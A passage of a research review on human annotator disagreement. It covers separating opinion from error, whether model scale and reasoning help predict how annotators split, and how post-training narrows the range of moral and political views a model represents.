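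The ideal data for separating opinion from error would have many ratings of each item from a varied group. *DICES* comes close, with over 2.5 million ratings of the safety of 1,340 conversations with chatbots. In one part, about 100 people each rated all 350 conversations. But a large number of ratings can show that a split is real without showing what caused it, and *DICES Dataset* (2023) states that more work is needed to distinguish sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

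### Disagreement about what is fair

Disagreement about fairness can be hard to attribute to error, because people may be applying different principles. Davani and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures two such principles separately. Equality means "equal treatment and equal outcome for individuals", while proportionality means that people are rewarded according to their merit or contribution.

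These principles can lead two people who both read the figures correctly to opposite verdicts on the bank whose northern applicants are more likely to default. Someone who puts equal outcomes first may want equal refusal rates in both districts, while someone who puts proportionality first may want each applicant's chance of a loan to depend on how likely they are to repay it.

Countries differ in how strongly people endorse such values, but the differences don't neatly follow national or regional lines. None of Davani and colleagues' six clusters matched a region. The cluster that agreed most with every kind of moral statement came mostly from the Indian, Arab and sub-Saharan African samples, and the one that agreed least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and East Asia. Some of this may reflect a habit of agreeing or disagreeing with survey statements in general. The questionnaire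 asks about broad principles, and people who share a principle may still disagree about a particular loan.

People also disagree about whether fairness is the issue at all. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) gives the example of a tweet saying that Donald Trump needed a reminder of what respect and integrity mean. Two of three trained annotators labelled it as about care, and the third as about fairness. Falk and Lapesa analysed three collections of texts that trained annotators had labelled for moral concerns or values, and found at least some disagreement on most items in each. Features such as length, complexity, emotion and irony explained only 3%, 10% and 18% of the variation in how much annotators disagreed in the three collections. Clearer writing would therefore probably remove only part of the disagreement, although these features measure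 clarity only roughly.

### Dividing the variation into parts

Chew and colleagues offer a statistical framework for separating these causes. They treat a label as a measurement that depends on several things at once:

label = f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

For a toxic comment j, μ_j is the reading that people broadly share, and δ_ij is how far annotator i's considered view departs from it. β_j is how difficult or ambiguous the comment is for everyone. ρ_i is the annotator's general tendency, such as being strict, and σ_ijt is the effect of tiredness or distraction on occasion t. More labels from more people will average out σ but won't remove δ, which is a real difference of opinion about that comment.

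Chew and colleagues applied the framework to the reviews that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected. They modelled the log-odds that an annotator would accept an explanation as a sum of an overall average and four effects:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 | Some annotators accept more explanations than others |
| Item | 0.97 | Some sentence pairs produce explanations that people in general find less convincing |
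| Pairing of writer and judge | 0.48 | Some annotators are especially likely to accept a particular person's explanations |
| Writer | 0.13 | The four annotators' explanations were about equally convincing |

A typical judge accepted a typical explanation about 91% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter would accept it 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept it 97% of the time.

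The results depended on what counted as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted only answers that annotators later rejected themselves, errors varied widely between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). On ambiguous items, annotators were more likely to depart from the consensus but less likely to reject their own answers, as we would expect if people sincerely read those items differently.

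Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having an individual truth for each annotator than a single shared truth. The evidence seems more mixed. They say that if annotators had individual truths, the writer and pairing effects should be much larger than the item effect, but both were smaller. The pairing effect also includes cases where people judged their own explanations, so some of it may be loyalty to their own work. The judge effect could reflect how strict each judge is overall, rather than their views about particular sentences.

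The model also can't isolate δ, a judge's reaction to a particular item, which is the part that matters most. That reaction is mixed with random slips in the leftover variation, which is about 58% of the total variation by the usual calculation for this kind of model. Separating δ from the slips would require asking the same people about the same items several times, preferably with more than four annotators.

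Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that these same four annotators had consistent habits. A classifier given one label and its explanation, with much of the item's content filtered out, identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When given the average of 50 such pairs, it was right 96% of the time. But these habits are partly writing style. One annotator wrote longer explanations and another used more words like "might", and neither habit shows a difference of opinion.

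### How much careful labelling can remove

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (AAAI 2025), Kraus and Kroll argue that researchers can minimise labelling noise with clear instructions, practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies. They recommend checking whether disagreements in a pilot come from the task's design or from people's own judgments.

Kraus and Kroll don't expect these measures to produce agreement on every task. They distinguish tasks by how much each depends on personal judgment. If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different numbers, at least one of them made a mistake. But people judging whether a text is sexist draw on their own experiences and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll think researchers should preserve their disagreement.

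Kraus and Kroll's own study shows that a lot of disagreement can remain even when participants are trained and screened. They asked people whether each of 50 questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer. All the participants first saw an example and did a practice question, and Kraus and Kroll excluded six of the 86 for failing an attention check. Agreement among the other 80 was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance. The questions were unusually hard, since Kraus and Kroll had picked ones on which two automatic classifiers disagreed. They also didn't run a version with poor instructions, so the study can't show how much disagreement their methods removed.

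### Telling error from opinion

Asking new annotators and checking whether the split recurs can expose flukes of small panels, like the three people who thought the woman with headphones must be listening to music. But this test can't distinguish error from opinion by itself, because a large population that makes mistakes at a steady rate will produce the same split every time.

Suppose 70% of annotators call a decision fair and 30% call it unfair. The table shows what further tests would find under three simplified explanations.

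| Cause of the split | New annotators | Same person asked twice | After careful instruction or discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone thinks it fair but slips 30% of the time | 70–30 again | Answers match 58% of the time | Moves towards 100–0 |
| 30% consistently misunderstand the case | 70–30 again | Answers nearly always match | Moves towards 100–0 |
| 30% understand it and think it unfair | 70–30 again | Answers nearly always match | Stays near 70–30 |

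Answers from two different people would match 58% of the time in all three cases. If people match their own earlier answers no more often than they match other people's, the disagreement is probably random error. If they match their own much more often, the disagreement comes from something stable, which could be an opinion or a misunderstanding.

Real annotators tend to fall in between. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had five annotators each score 60 images a second time. Each annotator's two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.79, while the correlation between different annotators was 0.67. If we treat these rank correlations as ordinary ones, about 21% of the variation in scores came from people's inconsistency with themselves and another 12% from stable differences between people, so inconsistency made up nearly two-thirds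 of the disagreement. This is one small study of pictures, and people may be more consistent about moral questions, on which they have firmer views.

Instruction and discussion can then help separate opinion from misunderstanding. The experts who rated AI safety proposals for the TASTE benchmark agreed more often after discussion, at least on the preferences they held most confidently, which suggests that they had overlooked things or read the proposals differently. But people may also give way to a confident colleague. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping annotators' explanations anonymous and letting each annotator decide separately.

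Instructions can also create agreement by changing what labellers are asked to judge. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers whose rules for classifying violence on television were so detailed that labellers agreed with one another but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have agreed with that classification.

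A fair test would therefore give annotators the facts they may have missed without telling them what to conclude. For the six-to-four comment, researchers could explain an unfamiliar slang term or show the message it replied to. If the four then call it toxic, they had probably misunderstood it. If researchers instead announce that any insult to a group counts as toxic, all ten may choose the same label even if four still think the comment is harmless.

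## Do larger and longer-reasoning models predict disagreement over hate speech and emotion?

A platform that could predict which posts will divide annotators could send those posts to human reviewers and leave the rest to a model. Ni and colleagues, whose study appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, tested whether larger models and longer reasoning make such predictions more accurate. They showed each model the annotators' guidelines and asked it to estimate what percentage of annotators would apply a given label.

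The study used five sets of labels. One covers hate speech on the social network Gab. Three come from GoEmotions and record whether a comment expresses a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. In the last, HelpSteer2, people chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. Every item had at least four annotators. Ni and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 random items from each set and on 200 contested ones, where at least two annotators, and between a third and a half of the total, had rejected the majority label.

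The researchers compared a chat model trained with RLHF and a reasoning model built on the same base at each of five sizes (8, 14, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters). The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from it. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a program can confirm its answer, for example by checking that its code passes a set of tests. The chat models answered either immediately or after writing out some reasoning. Every model ran with and without five worked examples in its prompt.

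### Size helps most with the majority label

For each dataset, type of model and prompt, Ni and colleagues correlated the models' scores with the logarithm of their size. This gave 30 correlations for each measure.

| What the model had to predict | Settings in which larger models did better |
|---|---|
| The majority label (random items) | 86.7% |
| Which items divide people (random items) | 73.3% |
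| The share who apply the label (random items) | 70.0% |
| The share who apply the label (contested items) | 56.7% |

The last figure is 17 of 30 settings, just over half, but the result is statistically significant by a small margin in a test that also accounts for the strength of each correlation.

Scale affected predictions of the majority label and of disagreement differently, most clearly for negative emotions. Larger models were better at predicting the majority label in five of the six settings, but in all six they were worse at estimating the share of annotators who saw a negative emotion and at identifying the comments that divided annotators.

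The percentages show how often size helped but not by how much, though the detailed scores allow a rough estimate. The table below gives the average gap between the predicted and actual shares on random items, across all five datasets, for prompts without worked examples. A smaller gap means a more accurate prediction.

| Parameters | Chat model answering at once | Chat model with written reasoning | Reasoning model |
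|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.305 | 0.270 | 0.251 |
| 14 billion | 0.246 | 0.235 | 0.220 |
| 32 billion | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.216 |
| 70 billion | 0.245 | 0.228 | 0.221 |
| 671 billion | 0.259 | 0.228 | 0.229 |

Nearly all the improvement came between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models with 671 billion parameters did slightly worse than those with 32 billion.

The models come from different families, so this doesn't prove that the benefit of size runs out at 32 billion parameters. Those with 8 and 70 billion parameters are versions of Meta's Llama, those with 14 and 32 billion are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the largest are DeepSeek's own. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had the smaller average gap in all six comparisons, but on contested items it had the smaller gap in only four. So size probably helps on ordinary posts, but the evidence is much weaker for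 posts on which people are closely divided.

### Reasoning helps, but reasoning models do worse on contested items

Ni and colleagues also counted how often each kind of reasoning improved a model's forecasts.

| Comparison | Which items divide people | Share (random items) | Majority label | Share (contested items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model with written reasoning beats the same model answering at once | 64% | 72% | 66% | 70% |
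| Reasoning model beats chat model | 40% | 62% | 36% | 18% |
| Reasoning model forced to reason for longer beats the same model stopping by itself | 62.5% | 65% | 47.5% | 60% |

Writing out some reasoning usually helped chat models (first row). But on contested items, the models derived from training on checkable answers beat their counterparts in only 18% of settings. To produce the longer reasoning in the last row, the researchers replaced the marker that ends a model's reasoning with the word "Wait", which improves results in mathematics. Here it improved forecasts of disagreement more often than not, but only the 65% figure was statistically significant.

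The reasoning models did better at predicting the majority label. They beat the chat models in 62.5% of settings when Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely label instead of a percentage and sampled ten replies.

To look for an explanation, the researchers read 40 Gab posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made very different forecasts. They report that in 85% of cases, R1's responses focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people from different backgrounds might react. For some posts attacking "the left", for instance, R1's responses didn't count the left as a protected group, while V3's included the argument that people on the left might find the posts offensive. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code leads a model to focus on the objective parts of a request.

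The reward used in such training makes this plausible. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the standard version, which is 1 for an answer that matches the correct one and 0 for any other. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 40% chance. A model that always gives the first answer gets an average reward of 0.6. A model that gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time averages only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always giving the likelier answer. That is sensible when one answer is correct, but a model that did the same when predicting people's opinions would understate disagreement.

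Some newer training methods also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, but that wouldn't necessarily help it predict disagreement. A model can be 100% confident that most annotators will call a post hateful, and be right, even if the other 40% don't. Ni and colleagues use this example to explain why the good calibration other researchers have found in reasoning models doesn't imply good forecasts of disagreement.

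Only the largest reasoning model, R1, was trained with RLVR. DeepSeek made the four smaller ones by training existing models to imitate R1's written solutions. The published scores give the 18% figure, or nine wins in 50, if a win means beating the chat model both with and without written reasoning. R1 won five of its ten comparisons, though some by tiny margins, while the four imitators won only four of 40. The poor overall result may owe more to imitation than to RLVR, although one pair of models is too few to settle this.

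The other reason is that forecasts near an even split score better on the contested items, which were chosen because annotators disagreed about them. V3's forecast was closer to an even split than R1's in 87.5% of the cases the researchers read. Such forecasts score worse on items where annotators agree, which probably explains why the reasoning models won 62% of the comparisons on random items.

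Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separated the effect of reasoning from that of training by comparing the probabilities that seven open reasoning models gave to each answer before and after reasoning. The items came from ChaosNLI, the language inference dataset with 100 labels per item. After reasoning, the probabilities were closer to the human distribution in 19 of 21 cases. On one of the dataset's three parts, this happened even though five of the seven models became less accurate at predicting the majority label.

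They then gave each model's reasoning to the others. On that same part of the dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The choice of which model read the text explained 83% of the variation in distance. The reasoning mostly determined which answer a model rated most likely, while the model's existing tendencies determined how much probability the other answers received. The task is about what sentences imply, so the same may not hold for hate speech.

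Takemoto found that reasoning brought small models closer to people's average preferences in the Moral Machine, but the test doesn't measure disagreement on individual dilemmas. On SimBench, which uses the spread of answers, Hu and colleagues found no improvement from more inference-time compute. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the results on reasoning and disagreement mixed.

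### Always guessing 50%

On each contested item, the minority share is between a third and a half, so a program that always answers "50%" is never off by more than 0.167. Very few of the language models did better than that.

| Forecaster | Average gaps below 0.167 on contested items |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 4 of 5 datasets (0.094 to 0.153) |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 3 of 5 datasets (0.109 to 0.166) |
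| Chat models, all sizes and prompts | 5 of 100 scores (0.156 to 0.165) |
| Reasoning models, all sizes and prompts | 0 of 50 scores (the best was 0.195) |

Three of the five successful chat-model scores came from the smallest model. ModernBERT and DeBERTa are even smaller by far, with roughly 0.4 billion parameters each. Ni and colleagues trained them to predict the share of annotators who applied a label, using 2,000 examples per dataset (1,250 for HelpSteer2).

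Even these successes may not beat the constant guess, because 0.167 is the guess's largest possible error, and its average error may be smaller. GoEmotions has at most five annotators per comment, so every contested comment with four or five annotators must have split 2-2 or 3-2. A guess of 50% misses those splits by 0 or 0.1. The lowest score any model achieved on the contested emotion items was 0.138, so none beat the constant guess there.

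The constant guess is still a poor forecast, because it is the same for a divisive post as for one that everybody finds harmless, and it misses the latter by 0.5. The test also penalises good forecasts. Suppose 20% of a large population would call a comment hateful. A panel of five people drawn from that population will still split three to two, one way or the other, about 26% of the time. If researchers keep only the comments with such splits, a perfect forecaster who says 20% will miss the panels' shares by 0.24 on average, while the constant guess misses by 0.1. Many of the models scored about 0.24, so some of their apparent error on contested items may come from small panels that happened to split.

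The random items give a fairer comparison with the fine-tuned models. DeBERTa's predictions were closer to the annotators' shares than any language model's on hate speech and on all three emotion labels. It also better identified which items divided people. On hate speech, its predicted variance had a correlation of 0.55 with the real variance, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. On these datasets, training on a few thousand examples with several human labels each improved predictions more than a thousandfold increase in parameters.

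The exception was HelpSteer2, where the fine-tuned models barely predicted which pairs of responses divided people. Their correlations were 0.02 or less, compared with 0.23 for the best language model. Yet ModernBERT had its best score, 0.094, on HelpSteer2's contested items, presumably because it had learned to make the constant guess, predicting close to 50% for every pair.

Adding five examples to a prompt did not replace this training, because the examples lowered the language models' performance more often than they raised it on all four measures. On HelpSteer2, they worsened the models' estimates of how the annotators split in all 15 settings. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, when given examples, often missed the range of human judgments on hate speech and offensive language.

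### Drawing many samples and picking the best

Another way to use inference-time compute is to have a model answer the same question several times and choose the best answer. This method, called best-of-N sampling, works well in mathematics. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested it as an entry in LeWiDi, a competition to predict how annotators disagree.

Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, made ten forecasts for each item. A second model rated every step of the reasoning behind each forecast as great, okay or bad. Ruiz and colleagues kept the forecast with the highest average rating and compared it with the average of all ten. The table shows the average distance from the human distribution, where lower is better. The first two columns use a different scale from the last two.

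| Method | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Irony | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every item | 1.14 | 2.89 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| One forecast from the model | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Best-rated of ten | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average of ten | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Closest of ten to the human answer | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Picking the best-rated forecast was almost no better than making a single one. When Ruiz and colleagues ran the same method on two sets of mathematics problems, it raised the rate of correct answers by 14% and 18%. (Those gains came with the best of three judges, while the main results on disagreement use only two of the three.)

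Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 60% of people find a reply ironic and three forecasts of that share are 45%, 60% and 90%. The forecasts are off by 15 points on average, but their mean, 65%, is off by only 5. A judge could do better still by picking the second forecast, but only if it could tell that the reasoning behind it was the soundest. That is harder here than in mathematics, where a faulty step often reveals a wrong answer, because all three forecasts could come with sensible reasons why some people would find the reply ironic and others wouldn't.

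Ruiz and colleagues don't think the obstacle is one of principle, because a forecast of disagreement can be right or wrong and the steps towards it can be sound or vague. They found that the model's reasoning was vaguer, and so harder to judge, on these tasks than in mathematics. The model also wrote about ten times as much on competition mathematics problems. They attribute both differences to post-training that concentrates on mathematics, code and logic, and suggest adding disagreement tasks to it.

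The last row of the table is their evidence that a better judge could achieve much more, but it probably overstates the potential gain. Most items in three of the four datasets had only four to six annotators, so the human distribution partly reflects chance. Picking the closest of ten forecasts after seeing the answer partly selects for matching that chance variation, which no judge could predict in advance.

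### Emotion labels and emotion uncertainty

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) tested newer models on all 28 GoEmotions labels. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B labeled each of 2,000 comments 40 times, and the paper treated the frequencies of each model's answers as its distribution. It compared these models with RoBERTa, a small older model already fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

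They measured the distance between the models' predicted distributions and the annotators' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If annotators split 60–40 on a comment and a model predicted 90–10, the divergence would be 0.09. They also measured the uncertainty of each distribution by its entropy, which is higher when answers are more spread out, and correlated the models' entropy with the annotators'.

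| Model | Distance from annotators (lower is better) | Correlation of uncertainty (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

The four language models were only slightly more uncertain where people disagreed. They did best on emotions people tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, and worst on ones a reader has to infer, such as realization. Qwen's lower distance seems to come from labelling comments neutral more often than people did, which led to fewer large errors. On a second dataset, where people rated how pleasant sentences were, Qwen again had the smallest average error, but GPT-5.4-mini ranked the sentences better (a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings, against 0.49 for Qwen).

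Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap takes fine-tuning on the task, "not model scale". Their experiment supports the claim about fine-tuning better than the claim about scale. Both open models had about 8 billion parameters, the developers of the other two haven't published their sizes, and Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge that models with 70 billion or more might do better. They also used repeated answers rather than stated percentages, and Ni and colleagues found that repeated answers understate what models can predict. RoBERTa also had the advantage of training on labels from the same pool of annotators whose labels it then had to predict, and any overlap between its training comments and the test comments would inflate its score.

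### Results with newer models

The models Ni and colleagues used date from 2024 and early 2025, as do some of those in the other studies, and the strongest current systems are several generations ahead. Newer work suggests that models can usefully forecast group opinion, but it has also found that reasoning can make those forecasts worse.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used 120 online comments, each judged for toxicity by at least 50 members of a given group, such as women. This avoids most of the noise from small panels. They asked models and separate human volunteers what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the actual percentage than a single volunteer's, and for women's judgments it was about as accurate as averaging three to five women's own judgments.

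A model can outperform several annotators and still be only a rough guide to how divided people are, because a few answers give an imprecise estimate. If 60% of a group find a comment toxic, the average of three to five answers will typically be off by 22 to 28 percentage points.

Amin and colleagues also give a formula that explains why drawing more samples has limited value. If k estimates each have an average bias μ and a variance V, and their errors have a correlation γ, the expected squared error of their mean is:

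μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Repeated answers from one model vary little, so most of its error is bias, which averaging can't remove. In the experiments, averaging several answers from the same model brought only modest gains.

They found that turning on a model's reasoning could make its estimates worse. They call the cause "criterion drift", in which the model stops estimating what the group thinks and starts applying a rule for what counts as toxic. Ni and colleagues saw a very similar effect in R1, but this study used a different dataset and a wider range of models.

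*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people who had labelled texts for published studies. In the studies where people agreed relatively well, the models' agreement with a held-out human annotator averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some drop is unavoidable when people disagree. Researchers would need to repeat Ni and colleagues' comparison within a single current family of models, on items with at least 50 annotators each, to find out whether newer and larger models are getting better at predicting how people's labels split.

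## Does post-training narrow the range of moral and political opinion a model represents?

Ni and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse than ordinary chat models on posts that divided people, perhaps because their training rewards a single correct answer. Post-training may also teach ordinary chat models to settle on one answer. One way to test this is to compare a chat model with its base model, the same network before post-training, because the two have the same number of parameters and learned from the same initial text.

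### Scores before and after post-training

Hu and colleagues made this comparison with SimBench, which combines 20 datasets of human answers. These include the Moral Machine, ChaosNLI, DICES, large opinion surveys from several continents, personality tests and choices between gambles. One part has 7,167 questions about broad populations, and another has 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people of a certain age or religion. For each question, a model predicts what share of people chose each answer. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even spread over all the answers scores 0.

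Of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8 out of 100. Its average distance from the human distribution was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an even spread. Ten models scored below zero, meaning their forecasts were worse than an even spread. Extra reasoning changed the scores of four models by only −1.4 to +1.2 points.

Larger models generally scored higher. Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds roughly the same number of points. Their results for two model families show that most of this gain appears only after post-training:

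| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | not tested | 28.4 |

Post-training lowered the scores of the smallest models and raised those of the larger ones. Even among the tuned Qwen models, the gains from scale shrank as the models grew. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 14 points, while going from 14 to 72 billion added only 7.

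The best models did well on opinion surveys but less well on moral dilemmas and gambles. They often did worse than predicting an even spread of answers on questions about manipulating others, believing conspiracy theories or finding jokes funny. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models less likely to express such views, even when answering for people who hold them. The five best models also did worse when the question concerned a specific group. Their scores fell by about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice and 5 for political groups, but only about 1 for men and women. These drops probably overstate the usual difficulty, because the researchers chose questions on which groups differed most.

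### Where people agree and where they don't

Post-training raises scores on questions where people agree and lowers them where people are divided. This is the benchmark's main result, but the overall scores don't show it. Hu and colleagues measured division by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people are evenly split among all the answers. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Where nearly everyone agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as entropy rose, reached zero at about 0.8, and then became a loss. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942.

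On a question with two answers, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. A comment that six in ten annotators call toxic has an entropy of 0.97, well inside the range where tuning hurts.

The correlation is so strong partly because it describes averages over many questions with similar entropy. Individual questions vary far more. In a regression on individual forecasts, entropy, dataset and model together explained only 17% of the variation in distance from the human distribution.

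It's also unclear how much base models know about divided opinion. Most scored only slightly better than an even spread across the answers would, so they may do well on divided questions just by giving every answer some weight. A better test would use questions on which people split about equally between two answers and almost nobody chooses a third, because a model that spreads its weight across all the answers would give the third too much.

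### Why training might favour one answer

Such a question also helps to explain the cause that Hu and colleagues propose. Imagine that 50% of people support a policy, 49% oppose it and 1% are unsure. Pre-training penalises a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution p to the model's distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Each term is weighted by p, so the penalty is large if the model gives little probability to an answer that many people choose. This objective is called mass-covering. Hu and colleagues argue that RLHF minimises the opposite kind of divergence, D(q‖σ) = Σ q ln(q/σ), where σ is a target distribution that favours highly rated answers. Here the weights come from the model's own distribution, q, so the penalty for ignoring a popular answer is small. This objective is called mode-seeking because it favours concentrating probability on one peak, or mode,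 of the target.

The table shows both penalties when the target is the human split.

| Forecast (support, unsure, oppose) | Mass-covering penalty | Mode-seeking penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 96%, 2%, 2% | 1.23 | 0.58 |
| 50%, 1%, 49% | 0 | 0 |

The even spread scores better than the one-sided forecast under the first objective and worse under the second. But both objectives are lowest when the model matches the human split exactly, so the direction of the divergence matters only when a model can't match its target.

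The choice of target is probably more important. In RLHF, the target is the starting model's distribution, reweighted towards answers with higher rewards, rather than the split of opinion among people. The reweighting gets stronger as k, the strength of optimisation, rises. If a model starts evenly divided between two answers and 55% of annotators prefer the supportive one, it will give that answer 55% of the time when k is 1, 88% when k is 10 and 98% when k is 20.

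This is a better explanation for narrow answers than for poor forecasts, because a forecast such as "55% support, 45% oppose" is a single response that a model could learn to give every time. SimBench's tuned models did far better when they stated percentages than when researchers read the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a similar difference on the General Social Survey, an American opinion poll. The models' results diverged from the human answers by 0.011 to 0.023 when they were asked for a distribution, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers.

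Scores from different stages of post-training also don't fully fit the idea that preference training is the main cause of the damage. OLMo 2 has public versions from before and after preference training. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 13.8 to −20.5 after it learned to imitate sample answers, then recovered to 9.4 after preference training. Over the same stages, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 15.9 to 11.3, then rose to 19.8. Only the 7-billion-parameter model got worse at both stages. These are overall scores, though, so they don't show what happened on divided questions alone.

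### The net effect of tuning

Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of tuning's effect comes from narrower forecasts. Tuning lowered the normalised entropy of a model's forecasts by 0.11 on average, and a full unit of entropy was worth 15.6 points, so the narrowing lowered scores by an estimated 1.74 points (using unrounded figures). Among forecasts with the same entropy, tuned models scored 6.46 points higher, probably because they followed the instructions better. The net effect of tuning is a gain of 4.72 points.

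The paper calls this a causal analysis, but it compares existing models rather than models trained for an experiment. Some of the 6.46 points may also come from a difference in method, since only the tuned models output percentages.

### An experiment on one-sided training

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, offer more direct evidence, because they did the post-training themselves. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individual autonomy and loyalty to the group. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of six such pairs of values, saving versions during training.

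When the models learned to imitate the favoured answers, they soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. Dierking and colleagues found the same kind of shift with RLHF and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

A strong default isn't necessarily harmful if users can override it. An assistant may suggest recipes with meat, for example, as long as it stops when the user turns out to be vegan. But the trained models also got worse at taking the other side when told to. At first they could do so easily, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instructions were. Their ability to argue for the other side in their own words lasted longer before it also declined.

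Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognize which of two answers expressed a given value. When a model failed to follow instructions on a question, it usually failed this test on that question too, so outright refusal explains only a small share of the failures. Further training on the recognition task restored much of the lost ability and left the models' defaults mostly unchanged. This suggests developers could give a model a firm default without making it unable to represent other views.

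The experiment shows that one-sided training can cause both kinds of narrowing, but it does not measure how much of either has happened in commercial models. Their developers combine many goals and data sources, and few would train a model to favour the same side of a value conflict every time.

### Verdicts and values in personal dilemmas

Released chat models give a narrow range of verdicts on personal dilemmas. Russo and colleagues tested ten such models on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which has 1,618 forum dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. GPT models missed the human share on these dilemmas by about 34 percentage points when readers were most divided. To make models less likely to repeat comments from their training data, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite more than 22,000 posts and kept only the 7% that it never recognised as coming from the forum.

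Across all the dilemmas, the best single model, OpenAI's o1, missed the human share by 23 points on average. A model that always repeated the majority verdict would do almost as well, missing by about 25 points, because the dilemmas are spread almost evenly between 50% and 100% agreement and the majority averages about 75%. Always forecasting an even split would also miss by about 25. Telling the models to answer as forum users of various ages and genders didn't help, and pooling the verdicts of all ten models reduced the gap only to 22 points.

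These figures describe the models' own verdicts, since Russo and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts.

The researchers also compared the reasons given for the verdicts. They used a language model to identify the values in each explanation and grouped them into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of value mentions in the models' explanations, while people's own ten most common made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared in both top tens, including autonomy, which made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

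Some of this difference is expected, because the human explanations came from dozens of people writing freely, while each model repeatedly answered the same request for a concise explanation. A single person asked 32 times would probably repeat themselves too. The study also included no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the narrowness.

Russo and colleagues widened the range by changing the prompt. For each topic, they estimated how often commenters appealed to each value. Then, for each human judgment, they drew a few values at random in those proportions and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and the top ten values' share of the models' mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles based on six broad moral categories, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement.

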